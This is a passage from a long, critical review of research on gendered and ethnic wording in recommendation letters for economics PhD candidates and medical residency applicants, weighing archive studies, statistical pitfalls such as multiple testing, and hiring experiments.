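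Letters for women in this archive were about as long as letters for men, at 1,081 words against 1,092. In medicine, by contrast, Trix and Psenka found that letters for women were shorter.

### Letters by the same writer

Female professors wrote 19 percent of the letters for women and 13 percent of those for men. Among letters about the same candidate, those by women contained more grindstone words than those by men, whatever the candidate's gender. Part of the raw gap in grindstone words may therefore come from who wrote the letters.

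To deal with this, Eberhardt and colleagues added writer fixed effects, so the regression compares each letter only with other letters by the same person. A professor who calls everyone hardworking no longer contributes to the gap, but one who says it mainly about women does. Only people who wrote for at least one man and one woman can contribute to this comparison, and they made up 18 percent of the 5,655 writers.

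Differences remained even within this group and were largest among writers who had written fewer than a third of their letters for women. These writers used more grindstone words and fewer ability words for women, and the gaps were wider than in the archive as a whole.

The researchers describe these writers as less experienced with female candidates, and suggest that experience may weaken stereotypes. But they measure the share of a professor's letters that are for women, not the number, so a professor who wrote three of ten letters for women counts as less experienced than one who wrote one of two. The result may have more to do with which professors women choose than with experience, and the researchers leave both explanations open.

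Two other comparisons fit the idea that people rely more on stereotypes when they know a candidate less well. Main advisors used more ability and standout words for women than the other referees did, and the gender gap in grindstone words was wider among the other referees. The most senior professors accounted for most of the grindstone gap, so a long career alone doesn't remove it.

Like controls for publications, fixed effects can't rule out that a professor's female students really differed from the male ones.

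### What happened to the candidates

Eberhardt and colleagues searched personal websites, university records and LinkedIn for each candidate's first job, and found it for 2,738 people. Women did no worse than men overall, with 596 of 830 (72 percent) becoming assistant professors or postdocs, compared with 1,269 of 1,908 men (67 percent).

The researchers then checked whether a letter's wording predicted the candidate's job. Among people who found these academic posts, a woman whose letter scored one standard deviation higher on grindstone words was about 2.6 percentage points less likely to work at one of the world's top 200 economics institutions. Grindstone words made no difference for men. Words about teaching and citizenship showed a similar pattern, with a drop of about 3.5 points for women and none for men. Standout words went with a slightly better chance of getting any academic job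 for men, but not for women.

At least two explanations fit these correlations. Employers may read "hardworking" as a sign of limited talent in a woman but not in a man, in which case the word itself hurts her. Or writers may use the word as plain praise for men but as a polite way to signal a weaker candidate for women. The woman then gets a less prestigious job because employers see the same weakness in her papers or interviews, regardless of the letter. Controls for publications and university rank only partly account for differences in candidate strength, since most candidates have published little at this stage. Only an experiment that changes the wording and keeps the candidate the same can separate the two explanations, and the same group later ran some.

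The statistical evidence is also fairly thin. The models with full controls test six word categories against three job outcomes, for 18 comparisons between men and women. Four pass the 0.05 threshold, and about one would be expected to pass by chance. Each observation in the models is also a letter rather than a person, so each person's job appears about three times.

Even if the link were causal, the average gap in wording would explain very little. Women's letters scored 0.05 standard deviations higher on grindstone words, and an increase of one standard deviation was associated with a drop of 2.6 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives 0.13 percentage points per letter, or 0.4 points if the effects of three letters add up. A woman whose letters dwell on her diligence could lose much more.

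### Recommendations to "top" departments

Word lists may miss the sentence that readers care about most. Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond, looked for that sentence in 6,362 letters for 2,227 people who had applied for economist jobs at a large American policy institution. The applicants had stated their gender and ethnicity on a voluntary form that hiring managers never saw. Hirtle and Kovner presented the paper, *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (2024, revised November 2025), at the economics profession's annual meetings in January 2026.

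Many letters for economists say what kind of department should hire the candidate. The researchers used software to find sentences with the word "department" and a word such as "top", "best" or "leading". The software then dropped those with "except", "outside" or similar words, because a phrase like "all but the very best departments" excludes the top ones. Afterwards the researchers read the results and made 300 corrections. In 268 cases the software had wrongly counted a sentence as a top recommendation, for instance because the writer meant a "top teaching college". Those errors were roughly a quarter of everything it had flagged, which suggests that studies can contain many errors if they count phrases without checking them by hand.

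About 12 percent of the letters had a top recommendation. The gap between women and men shrinks as the comparison becomes stricter.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap for women, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | −2.7 | 0.9 |
| Ethnicity and field | −2.2 | 0.9 |
| The above and the PhD institution | −1.6 | 0.8 |
| The above and the writer's gender, ethnicity and rank | −1.3 | 0.8 |
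| Ethnicity, field, institution and the individual writer | −0.8 | 1.3 |

The last two gaps are not statistically significant. The final comparison uses only writers with more than one letter, and its standard error is so large that the true gap could be zero or as wide as the one in the first row.

Hirtle and Kovner attribute much of the gap to letters for women coming more often from female professors, who give fewer top recommendations to anyone. But accounting for the writer's characteristics only reduces the gap from 1.6 to 1.3 points. Most of the overall decline comes earlier, when they account for field and university. They also write that the gap is larger when the writer is a woman, but this compares women recommended by women with men recommended by men. They estimate a gap of 0.6 points among candidates recommended by women and 1.5 among those recommended by men, a difference well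 within the margin of error.

Women's letters also had more grindstone words. With controls, the gap was 0.016 percent of all words, or about one extra word in every five or six letters. This fits the British estimate of one extra word in every 25 closing passages, since a whole letter is more than five times as long. Among letters by the same writer, the gap fell to 0.005 percent and was no longer significant.

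Ethnicity made a larger difference than gender. Letters for Asian candidates were about 6 percentage points less likely to have a top recommendation, and this gap didn't shrink when the researchers compared letters by the same writer. These letters also had slightly more grindstone words. The commenter on Blattman's blog suggested that Asian writers use such words more and that an effect of nationality could be mistaken for one of gender. Asian writers in this archive did not use them significantly more. But 39 percent of the women in the British archive were Asian, compared with 29 percent of the men, so a study that ignores candidates' ethnicity could mistake some of the difference between ethnic groups for a gender gap.

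A top recommendation was associated with a 17-percentage-point higher chance of a job in a top 20 department. Only 6 percent of the candidates got such a job. With letters and other characteristics held constant, women were 3.3 points more likely than men to get one. In the May 2025 version of the paper, Hirtle and Kovner found no meaningful difference, but their faculty lists then covered only half of the cohorts. Multiplying women's 1.3-point shortfall in top recommendations by the 17-point advantage gives a loss of about 0.2 points, far less than the 3.3 points in women's favor.

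That earlier version left open whether good letters cause good careers or merely reflect the ability of good economists. In November the researchers argued for a causal effect, using a method called instrumental variables, which requires something that affects the career only through the letter. They chose the writer's general generosity. If some professors praise everyone, their students get better letters by luck, and any advantage those students have must come from the letter. Their estimate was the same as before, 17 points for a top recommendation.

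This argument assumes that generous professors have no better students than strict ones. The researchers consider that reasonable because students mostly choose an advisor by field. But a professor who attracts the best students in a field will write many glowing letters without being generous. The researchers also estimate a professor's generosity from the letters in the archive, which, as they describe it, include the letter under study. If a professor has only two letters, the candidate's own letter makes up half of the estimate and brings back the information about talent that the researchers wanted to remove. One would then expect the result to barely change, so the causal claim remains unproven.

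It's unclear from publication records whether the letters were accurate. Women in the sample published about a third fewer papers in the top 100 journals during their first years after the PhD, which might mean that their recommenders judged their prospects correctly. But Hirtle and Kovner cite research by the economist Erin Hengel, who found that journals hold women's papers to higher standards and keep them in review for longer.

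### Measuring closeness instead of counting words

A word list covers only the words its compilers thought to include, and tf-idf doesn't account for what a word refers to. Baltrunaite, Casarico and Rizzica (2022), in *Women in economics*, tried to solve both problems with word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, which software calculates from the words that tend to occur near it. Words that appear in similar contexts, like "diligent" and "hardworking", get similar numbers, so researchers can measure how close any two words are.

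Two institutions that hire economists in Italy gave the researchers access to their application files under strict confidentiality agreements. The files covered ten years of applicants at one institution and five at the other. The candidates had named referees 25,778 times, but some referees never sent a letter and a few wrote in Italian, which left 21,533 letters. Many candidates had applied to both institutions or to two departments of the same one, and removing the duplicate letters reduced the total to 18,925.

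Eberhardt and colleagues had deleted pronouns, but Baltrunaite and colleagues replaced the candidate's name and every personal pronoun with a made-up word that contains the candidate's gender and an identification number. "She is diligent" becomes something like "candidate_female_17 is diligent". This lets the software learn which words writers use near female candidates and which near male ones, whereas researchers replaced such words in the anesthesiology archive to hide gender. The labels are imperfect because a pronoun can also refer to a coauthor.

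The researchers removed headers, signatures, numbers and stop words and reduced words to their dictionary forms, which cut the average letter from 1,029 words to 536. They also calculated tf-idf scores, using a slightly modified formula that keeps very frequent words from dominating. They concluded that these scores mostly reflect what a candidate works on and give little information about how the writer sees the candidate.

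Eberhardt and colleagues decided against using embeddings because the method can work poorly on small collections of text. The closing passages they analyzed contained 852,000 terms, and they cite work that treats even 1.5 million as small. Baltrunaite and colleagues used whole letters and so had about 10 million words.

They started from lists of standout, grindstone, agentic and communal words and found that writers linked women more closely with hard work and diligence, and men with brilliance. Female professors paid more attention to personality than male professors did, but equally for men and women. Only male professors treated the two differently. In the British study, by contrast, both male and female writers used more grindstone words for women. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

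Unlike the British letters, those in the Italian archive were slightly shorter for women, averaging 993 words compared with 1,030 for men. Women also had slightly fewer letters, partly because their referees more often failed to send one.

Baltrunaite and colleagues estimate that how letter writers describe candidates accounts for about 5 to 8 percent of the gender gaps in early careers. In their sample, 17 percent of the men and 12 percent of the women had become associate professors by 2021. If the same share applies to that 5-point gap, wording would explain about 0.25 to 0.4 percentage points of it. The rest must come from other things, such as field, publications, and what happens after hiring. This estimate is correlational too, and it mixes people who had been on the market for one year with people who had been on it for ten.

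In all three archives, letters for women emphasize effort more, but the archives are not independent. Economists send the same letters to every employer, the archives overlap in time, and a candidate who applied widely could appear in all of them. Some of the agreement may come from researchers reading the same letters.

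## Letters for medical residency applicants and why the studies disagree

American medical graduates compete for residencies in a market about as centralized as the one for economists. Most specialties use the Electronic Residency Application Service, which sends each program an applicant's form, transcript, evaluations and letters. The programs interview some applicants and rank them, the applicants rank the programs, and a national computer match uses both sets of rankings to assign applicants to programs. By the end of the season, every program has a full set of letters on file, along with the applicants' gender, exam scores and publications. A staff doctor with permission and a copy of LIWC, the word-counting program, can analyze them all.

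Rana, Malerba and Shanker (2026), in *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation*, cite a 2021 survey in which 93 percent of neurology program directors said letters influenced whom they interviewed. They expect letters to become more important because the first part of the national licensing exam is now graded only pass or fail.

These archives overlap, as the economists' do. For example, *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants* uses letters sent to a two-year program for trained surgeons, which receives applications from 72 percent of applicants nationally.

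### How many studies find a difference

For *Gender bias in reference letters for residency and academic medicine*, Khan, Kirubarajan and colleagues (2023) searched three databases up to July 2020. They found 16 studies of letters for residencies and medical faculty posts, covering 12,738 letters for 7,074 applicants, 32 percent of them women. Seven of the 11 studies that examined gendered adjectives reported a significant difference between men and women. In six of those seven, writers described women in more communal terms, such as "compassionate", and men in more agentic ones, such as "leader". Several studies also reported more doubt raisers in women's letters and more remarks about their private lives or looks. In the only study that tracked match results, men did better, but that doesn't show that the letters were the reason.

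The 64 percent is a vote count, so it shows how often studies found a statistically significant difference but doesn't show how large the differences were. A small study counts as much as a big one, and researchers who test many kinds of words have more chances to find a significant difference. The direction of the results is somewhat better evidence. If the direction of each of the seven differences were random, six or more would match the stereotype only about 6 percent of the time.

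By contrast, a review of a single specialty found no evidence of bias against women. *How Prominent Are Gender Bias, Racial Bias, and Score Inflation*, by Burkhart, Lavu and colleagues, covered eight studies of letters for orthopaedic surgery, with 18,987 letters for 6,179 applicants. Most of the studies that examined word choice found stronger words in the letters for women.

### Eight archives side by side

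Most of the individual studies use the same method as Lin and colleagues' ophthalmology study, running text software over one program's letters and comparing the averages for men and women. *Gender and Racial Bias in Radiology Residency Letters of Recommendation* (Grimm, Redmond and colleagues, 2019) did this at Duke University. *Gender Differences in the Language of Lors* (Woo, Abramowicz and colleagues, 2021) did it for one anesthesiology program, and *Evaluation of Gender Bias in Psychiatry Residency Letters of Recommendation* (Raml, Kerlek and colleagues, 2026) did it for a psychiatry program's 2023–2024 applicants. Neurology has two such studies, the one by Rana and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York and *Linguistic Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation* (Chen, Linares Lopez and colleagues) at Duke. The emergency medicine study, *The Standardized Letter of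 Evaluation Narrative*, began with 1,117 applicants and ended with one letter each for 822 of them.

| Specialty | Letters | What the researchers compared | Gender differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 2,624 for 736 applicants | Agentic and communal words, with controls | 8% more agentic words for women; no significant communal gap |
| Ophthalmology | 1,318 for 440 applicants | Nearly 90 measures | Four, with effect sizes of 0.11 to 0.13 |
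| Emergency medicine | 822 for 822 applicants | 16 categories | Women: about two more social words and one more ability word per letter |
| Anesthesiology | 1,132 for 316 applicants | 23 measures | More ability words for women, more tentative words for men |
| Cardiothoracic surgery | 1,707 for 553 applicants | 30 themes | More on humility, professionalism and integrity for men, more on leadership for women |
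| Psychiatry | 1,739 | 96 categories | Only words that refer to a man or a woman |
| Neurology, New York | 431 | 16 measures, stricter threshold | None overall; more words like "gentleman" in full professors' letters for men |
| Neurology, Duke | 2,490 for 683 applicants | Many LIWC categories | More social, positive and leadership language for women, more "authentic" language for men |

Little in the last column resembles the pattern in the review by Khan and colleagues. Differences in how letters describe competence mostly favor women, and two orthopaedic studies add to this evidence. *Current Orthopaedic Residency Letters of Recommendation Are Not Biased by Gender* (Lipa, Greene and colleagues, 2021) compares letters for 71 women and 111 men, matched by medical school and similar exam scores. The women's letters were longer and more often mentioned ability, achievement and leadership.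 *Evaluating Changes in the Language Used in Letters of Recommendations* (Dai, Appiah-Ofori and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,523 letters for people interviewed by one orthopaedic program. Male writers used more achievement and power words for women, and more research words for men.

Urology and general surgery fit the older pattern better. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation*, which summarizes earlier medical studies, reports that among 460 urology letters, those for men had more words about drive, work and power. Letters for 332 surgical residency applicants used agentic and standout words mostly for men, and communal words, grindstone words and doubt raisers mostly for women. *Systematic review of specialist selection methods* reports a similar gap in agentic words for transplant surgery but describes the study as exploratory and limited in statistical power. Healio's *Letters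 of recommendation for OB/GYN residents do not show gender, racial biases* (2021) reported no sign of gender bias in 3,060 obstetrics and gynecology letters for 834 applicants.

The cardiothoracic researchers suggest that working alongside many women protects letter writers against bias, and Rana and colleagues explain their null result the same way. But letters in orthopaedics lean in women's favor, even though only about 6 percent of practicing American orthopaedic surgeons are women, by the figures Dai and colleagues cite. The women who apply may be strong candidates. *Gender differences in emergency medicine standardized letters of evaluation* (Mannix, Monteiro and colleagues, 2022) found that letter writers also gave women slightly higher ratings, averaging 2.68 against 2.48 for men on the overall assessment.

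Researchers are also inconsistent about what they call bias. Lipa and colleagues found that letters for women were longer and more positive, but their title describes the letters as "not biased by gender". The same gap in men's favor would probably have been called bias. Lin and colleagues found slightly more "leisure" words in men's letters and described their results as consistent with studies in other fields, although those studies had mostly found something different.

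One published difference in letter length is probably an error. According to the abstract of the cardiothoracic study, men's letters were longer, averaging 518 words against 492 for women's. But the average for all the letters is 498, and since three-quarters of them were for men, those figures would put it at about 512. Swapping the two numbers gives an average of exactly 498, so women probably got the longer letters.

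### Twenty categories and one false alarm

Suppose that writers describe men and women identically on average, and that a researcher compares 20 unrelated word categories at the 5 percent level. Each comparison has a 95 percent chance of correctly showing no difference. The chance that at least one of the 20 gives a false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64 percent. By coincidence, this is also the share of studies that reported a difference in the review by Khan and colleagues. In practice word categories overlap, which changes the exact figure, but the problem remains.

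The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to fall below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. Neither of the emergency medicine results would pass (their p-values are 0.02 and 0.04, and the corrected threshold is 0.003), nor would the two in anesthesiology or the four in ophthalmology. In psychiatry, 96 tests should produce about five false positives. Raml and colleagues got two positive results, for male and female reference words, which show only that the software can distinguish the two groups of letters. The cardiothoracic results are more convincing. Testing 30 themes should produce one or two false positives, but the researchers report five differences between men's and women's letters, four of them with p-values below 0.01. These differences are small, though. For example, male writers used about one humility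 word per ten letters for men and one per 20 for women.

Rana and colleagues applied the correction for multiple tests, with a threshold of 0.003 for their 16 tests. Their one positive result, from the letters by full professors, has a p-value of 0.002. But it comes from a breakdown by academic rank that involved 44 tests, for which the threshold is 0.0011. By chance alone, at least one of 44 independent tests would produce a p-value that low about 8 percent of the time. The finding concerns words such as "gentleman", "wife" and "husband", and the reported scores seem to leave out letters with no such words, so the comparison may include far fewer than the 103 letters that professors wrote.

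The correction makes small differences hard to detect. With 192 letters for men and 239 for women, a true effect size of 0.1, about what researchers find in this field, would pass the 0.003 threshold less than 3 percent of the time. Rana and colleagues conclude that programs can go on using narrative letters, but their sample could only have ruled out fairly large gaps. At Duke, with almost six times as many letters, Chen and colleagues found two differences with p-values below 0.0001, which would remain significant after any reasonable correction. One was in social words, which scored 16.5 in letters for women and 15.9 in letters for men. If these are percentages of all words, as is usual with LIWC, the gap is three words in a 500-word letter. The two neurology studies could therefore be describing the same small gap, even though one reports no difference and the other reports several.

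A result that recurs in new sets of letters is more convincing than one that passes a strict threshold once. The greater use of ability words for women may be such a result. The emergency medicine team had already found it in an earlier set of 237 letters, and the anesthesiology and orthopaedic studies agree. Another may be men's higher scores on LIWC's "authentic" measure, which its developers based on research into how true stories differ from invented ones. On a scale of 100, men's letters scored 0.80 points higher in ophthalmology and 0.78 higher in neurology at Duke, and Lin and colleagues note a difference in the same direction in urology. Readers probably wouldn't notice differences this small.

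### Three letters about one person

Most of these studies treat each letter as a separate piece of evidence. But letters for one applicant describe the same person, so three letters contain less information than letters for three different people. How much less depends on how similar they are:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of letters per applicant and ρ is the share of a measure's variation that lies between applicants. Dividing the total number of letters by the design effect gives the number of independent letters that would be equally informative.

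Madera and colleagues estimated that the correlation (ρ) between psychology letters for the same applicant was 0.14 for doubt. Ophthalmology applicants had three letters each, so the same ρ would give a design effect of 1.28, and their 1,318 letters would provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. The four p-values that Lin and colleagues report, from 0.023 to 0.047, would rise to between 0.045 and 0.079. Only one would still be below 0.05, even before correcting for the other tests.

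Letters for the same applicant may resemble one another. In radiology, Grimm and colleagues accounted for this with a multilevel regression model. The emergency medicine researchers avoided the problem by using only the letter from each applicant's first rotation in the specialty.

Repeat letter writers raise a similar difficulty. A department head may write for every student who applies in the specialty, and the cardiothoracic researchers acknowledge that they didn't account for this. Who writes for whom also matters in their study, as it did in economics. Women wrote 14 percent of the letters for women and 9 percent of those for men, and female writers used more leadership words than male writers did for applicants of both genders. When the researchers looked at male and female writers separately, the gap in leadership words between male and female applicants was no longer significant in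 either group.

### Word lists, controls and samples

The dictionaries use similar category names but often put different words in them. In radiology, "dedication" was one of three words behind most of the gap in agentic language. Trix and Psenka had "dedicated" on their grindstone list, so the same sentence could count as a stereotype of women in one study and of men in another. Khan and colleagues give "exceptional" as an example of an agentic word, while most other researchers call it a standout word. Rana and colleagues include "AOA", the name of an honor society, in their standout list, so mentioning membership, which is already on the applicant's CV, raises the score. Their ability scores look wrong because they are close to 60, while most of the other custom categories score below 2, and ability words can't make up 60 percent of a letter.

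Grimm and colleagues took the most care with their list. They checked how writers used each term and dropped "dominance", for example, because it often appeared in the phrase "autosomal dominance", a pattern of genetic inheritance.

The studies differ just as much in what they control for. The radiology model adjusts for exam scores, research output, medical school and the writer's rank. Lin and colleagues checked that the men and women had similar records and then compared the letters directly. In the cardiothoracic surgery study, men averaged the 61st percentile on the surgeons' training exam and women the 51st, but the researchers compared the letters without adjusting for the difference. Men's letters in that study referred somewhat more often to their fund of knowledge, which may accurately reflect their higher scores.

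Even two programs in the same specialty can yield different samples of letters. Rana and colleagues kept only letters that adult neurologists had written for graduates of American medical schools. Chen and colleagues excluded only applicants without letters and analyzed more than three letters per person, presumably including some from other specialties.

### Comments after a single shift

Liu, Dubosh and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations*, tried to avoid relying on word lists. They gathered 3,162 comments, typically 28 words long, that emergency physicians at several institutions had written about medical students after single shifts. Each comment came with an overall rating from 0 to 3. After removing names and gendered pronouns, the researchers trained the language model BERT to predict the rating from the comment and compared its errors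 for men and women. If supervisors wrote less positive comments about women than about men with the same rating, the women's real ratings would tend to be higher than the model predicted.

One study compared supervisors' written comments with their ratings and found no significant gender gap between the two (p = 0.52). Supervisors rated women slightly higher, by 0.08 points, and their comments were consistent with that. But the model used to predict ratings from the comments was right only 46 percent of the time, and human readers only 51 percent, so the study could have missed a small gap. The method also can't detect bias when a supervisor underrates a woman in both the comment and the score, because the two still match.

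Liu and colleagues also counted words in 15 categories and corrected for multiple tests. Agentic adjectives appeared in under 2 percent of comments for both sexes. The only statistically significant difference was in words such as "families", "babies" and "kids", which appeared in 18 percent of the comments about women and 8 percent of those about men. Some of these comments describe how a student talked with patients' families, and others how the student worked with children. Women may have seen more young patients, or supervisors may have paid more attention to these skills in women.

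### Standardized letters and writing guidelines

Emergency medicine introduced a standard letter form in 1996, and several other specialties have followed. The form combines ratings with a narrative of at most 250 words. Its instructions ask about weaknesses and about qualities such as leadership and compassion, so they prompt writers to discuss agentic and communal traits for every applicant. Many departments also write these letters as a group.

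The researchers who found few differences in emergency medicine suspect that the standardized form is the reason. They describe a 2017 study in which Friedman and colleagues compared standardized and narrative letters for otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). Writers using the standardized form mentioned women's appearance less often and called women "bright" more often, though they still described women more often as "team players". *Racial and ethnic bias in letters of recommendation in academic medicine* (2024), a review of research on race, also reports fewer wording differences in standardized letters.

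Length may explain part of this, because scores for such short narratives vary more, which makes a gap of the same size harder to detect. The emergency medicine researchers propose a better test, in which the same author writes both a standard form and a full letter for each candidate.

Standardized letters have not removed gender differences everywhere. Rana and colleagues cite an analysis of standardized neurosurgery letters in which women more often got "letters of minimal assurance", a category Trix and Psenka introduced, and their letters used more adjectives related to teaching. *Race and Gender Bias in Narrative Letters of Recommendation* (2025) cites earlier evidence of gender bias in standardized letters for plastic surgery.

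The ratings on the form are inflated, like the prose. In two of the orthopaedic studies that Burkhart and colleagues reviewed, writers placed 36 percent of applicants in the top 10 percent in one and 42 percent in the other. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that each letter include the average and spread of the writer's ratings, so that readers can see how generous the writer usually is.

Guidelines are a lighter remedy, since they only suggest what a letter should cover. In 2017, an association of internal medicine departments issued some for program directors, who write letters for residents applying for further training. *Race and Gender Bias in Internal Medicine Program Director Letters of Recommendation* (2021) compares 56 letters for applicants chosen for interviews by a leading cardiology program. In the letters that followed the guidelines, the researchers saw less communal language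 about applicants from underrepresented groups. The contrast with other applicants remained, though, and the few examples of hedging and faint praise were all about underrepresented applicants, such as a resident who "frequently completes most required tasks" on time.

The researchers also noticed how letter writers connected one compliment to another. One wrote that a woman did not call attention to herself, "but" that her medical knowledge was apparent. The "but" makes her modesty sound like a fault. Another writer called a man "simultaneously a compassionate caregiver and an intellectually curious scientist".

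The study is weak evidence about gender. The researchers grouped women with Black and Latinx applicants of either sex, and several of their examples concern Black men. The two coders knew each applicant's race and gender and were looking for bias. Program directors also chose whether to follow the guidelines, and those who did may already have written letters differently.

Random assignment would deal with that last problem. Researchers could give the guidelines to a random half of the letter writers in a specialty and compare the letters at the end of the season. Workshops like the one Mieso and colleagues describe, which teach writers to spot and avoid gendered adjectives, need the same kind of test. In emergency medicine and radiology, the gap that such advice could close is at most a word or two per letter, and the letters for women have the additional words.

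## Experiments on whether the wording changes who is chosen

Gendered wording keeps women from getting jobs only if writers describe equally good men and women differently and readers then choose differently because of it. Archived letters can't show whether either happens, because an unrecorded weakness could explain both a woman's letters and the job she got. The British economics archive has this problem. Committees also weigh other things, including the candidate's research, the interview and internal politics.

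The overall strength of a letter can matter. Madera and colleagues cite an experiment in which professors were more likely to invite a hypothetical applicant to campus if the applicant's letter was strong than if it was weak. The differences between letters for men and women are much subtler than the difference between a strong letter and a weak one.

### Communal words and six professors

In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009), Madera, Hebl and Martin began with 624 letters for 194 applicants for eight junior posts in a psychology department. They ran LIWC with their own lists of communal and agentic adjectives and built two broader measures from its ready-made categories. They controlled for seven facts about the applicants, including their publications.

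Letters for women had more communal adjectives and more social words, and letters for men had more agentic adjectives. The difference in agentic adjectives was significant only with the controls; without them, the correlation with gender was 0.11 and not significant. The broader agentic measure, which counts words like "earn" and "insight", did not differ significantly between men and women.

The social measure includes "him", "her", "they" and "children", so a writer could raise a woman's score by using more pronouns or by describing her research on child development. The researchers also had three people rate how agentic and communal each letter seemed. These ratings correlated only weakly with the word counts (between 0.12 and 0.19), so the counts captured little of what a reader would notice.

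To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers gave the letters to six psychology professors, after removing names and schools and replacing every "he" or "she" with "he/she". All six professors rated the same 25 letters, and each rated another 100 that nobody else did. They imagined that each applicant wanted a tenure-track job in their department, and rated on nine-point scales how willing they would be to hire the applicant and whether the applicant was a "top-notch" candidate.

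Ratings were lower for letters with more communal language, dropping roughly a third of a point for each standard deviation increase. Neither agentic language nor the applicant's gender was significantly related to the ratings, although the researchers had predicted that men would do better.

The study doesn't show that such differences cost women jobs or promotions, although a press release about it, *Recommendation letters could cost women jobs, promotions* (2010), warned that they "may be costing women jobs and promotions in academia and medicine". The letters were for psychology posts, and the unadjusted gap in ratings was about 0.25 points in men's favor, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 194 people. With wording and the other controls held constant, the gap was 0.05 points. The researchers argue instead for an indirect effect, in which women get more communal letters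 and communal letters get lower ratings. Multiplying their two estimates gives a loss of about 0.2 points for women, close to the unadjusted gap. The indirect effect may therefore be real, but the evidence for it is weak.

The professors read real letters, which differed in more than their communal words. A writer with little to report about someone's research may describe the person's kindness instead. The data fit this to some extent, because applicants with more publications had less communal letters, and publications predicted the ratings better than any wording did. The study controlled for the number of papers but not their quality. The professors also didn't know the applicants' gender, so their ratings can't show whether readers penalize warmth more in women than in men.

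### What one doubtful sentence costs

The same group, now counting 174 applicants, later had people read these 624 letters for doubt raisers. Letters for women averaged 0.69 doubt raisers and letters for men 0.55, a difference of about one for every seven letters. The gap is about 0.17 standard deviations for the counts and 0.28 for a combined score that includes how strong the coders thought the doubts were. At least one doubt raiser appeared in 54 percent of letters for women and 51 percent of letters for men, a much narrower gap than in Trix and Psenka's medical letters.

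Letters for women more often had open criticism (14 percent, against 10 percent for men), hedging (20 against 15) and faint praise (30 against 24). Irrelevant remarks were slightly more common in letters for men. Two-thirds of these doubt-raising remarks were about research. One writer said a woman was "unlikely to become a superstar", and another said a man's projects "seemed stuck approximately 90% of the way to publication".

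For the experiment, Madera and colleagues emailed professors and asked them to pass the study on. The 305 participants came from psychology, engineering, business and other fields. Each read a one-page letter for a junior faculty applicant called AA and rated AA's research competence from 1 to 7. The letters differed only in AA's gender and one sentence about research.

| What the sentence about research did | AA as a man | AA as a woman | Both |
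|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt raiser: AA "will be a solid independent researcher" | 3.81 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| Irrelevance: added that AA skis and likes photography | 3.78 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Faint praise: predicted that AA would be "better than average" | 3.66 | 3.34 | 3.52 |
| Hedging: was "uncertain" that AA could become one of the best | 3.15 | 3.67 | 3.43 |
| Criticism: said AA lacked the skills to be the best | 2.56 | 3.21 | 2.89 |

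Open criticism lowered the applicant's rating by about 0.9 points, or 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for one sentence. Madera and colleagues report that hedging also lowered the ratings significantly, but the averages don't support this well. Letters with hedging averaged 0.35 points lower than letters with no doubt raiser, with around 50 readers in each group, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12. Faint praise and irrelevance made no significant difference, and none of the sentences changed the ratings of AA's teaching.

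The researchers found no significant difference between the penalties for men and for women. Criticism and hedging hurt the man more in this sample, while faint praise hurt the woman more. With fewer than 40 readers for most versions of the letter, the researchers could have missed a sizable difference in either direction.

Even the letter without a doubt raiser scored below the midpoint of 4, perhaps because "solid" is weak praise by the standards of recommendation letters. A doubtful sentence may have a larger or smaller effect in a glowing letter.

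Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the harm. Open criticism lowered ratings by 0.89 points and appeared 4 percentage points more often in letters for women. Hedging appeared 5 percentage points more often in their letters and lowered ratings by 0.35 points, if that effect is real. The average woman would then lose about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale, with a few women losing nearly a whole point and most losing nothing.

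### Julia, Thomas and three closing paragraphs

Neither psychology study tested whether writers treat identical candidates differently. Hochleitner and colleagues tested both writers and readers in two experiments in July 2022.

For the first experiment, the researchers invited 13,185 academic economists in 21 countries, and 1,020 of them (8 percent) completed the survey. Everyone read about the same imaginary PhD student, from a university in the world's top 20, whose paper on an income tax holiday would probably appear in a leading journal. The student was named Julia Miller for half the participants and Thomas Miller for the other half. The researchers had tested these names beforehand to make sure people did not associate them with different ethnic or social backgrounds.

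The experiment used three versions of a letter's closing paragraph, about 140 words long and identical except for three sentences. The ability version called the candidate "an extremely bright and creative deep thinker", the grindstone version "an extremely hardworking and dedicated researcher", and the neutral version "a great candidate". All three also described the candidate as pleasant and collegial, so the experiment compares talent with effort and does not test communal language.

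The researchers assigned 506 of the economists to be recommenders, who chose the paragraph they would use. The other 514 were recruiters, who read all three paragraphs about the same candidate and chose the one most likely to make them offer an interview.

The second experiment, on the online platform Prolific, used real payments and participants who had degrees but weren't economists. A hundred candidates took two short quizzes on mathematics, finance and history. Each of 959 recommenders saw one candidate's gender and score on the first quiz, then chose an ability, grindstone or neutral letter for that candidate. Recommenders earned £0.50 if a recruiter hired their candidate. Each of 959 recruiters saw three candidates of the same gender with different letters, but not their scores. Each hired one and earned £0.10 for every question that person got right on the second quiz.

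Recruiters in both experiments clearly preferred the ability letter.

| Recruiters' choice | Ability | Grindstone | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, Julia | 60.8% | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Economists, Thomas | 56.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Online, female candidates | 60.7% | 28.0% | 11.3% |
| Online, male candidates | 54.5% | 31.5% | 14.0% |

The preference was somewhat stronger for women, but the evidence for this gender difference is weaker. After adjusting for the recruiters' characteristics, the only gender gap among economists that was significant at the 0.05 level was for the grindstone letter, which was 9 percentage points less popular for Julia. Online, the ability letter was 6 points more popular for women, a gap significant only at the 0.10 level.

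Recruiters also favored women overall. The economists rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to invite the candidate, and they gave Julia about half a point more than Thomas whichever letter she had. Online recruiters who considered a single candidate were 8.6 percent more likely to hire a woman. Earlier experiments cited by Madera and colleagues also found that professors preferred women over equally qualified men.

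### Who withheld the ability letter

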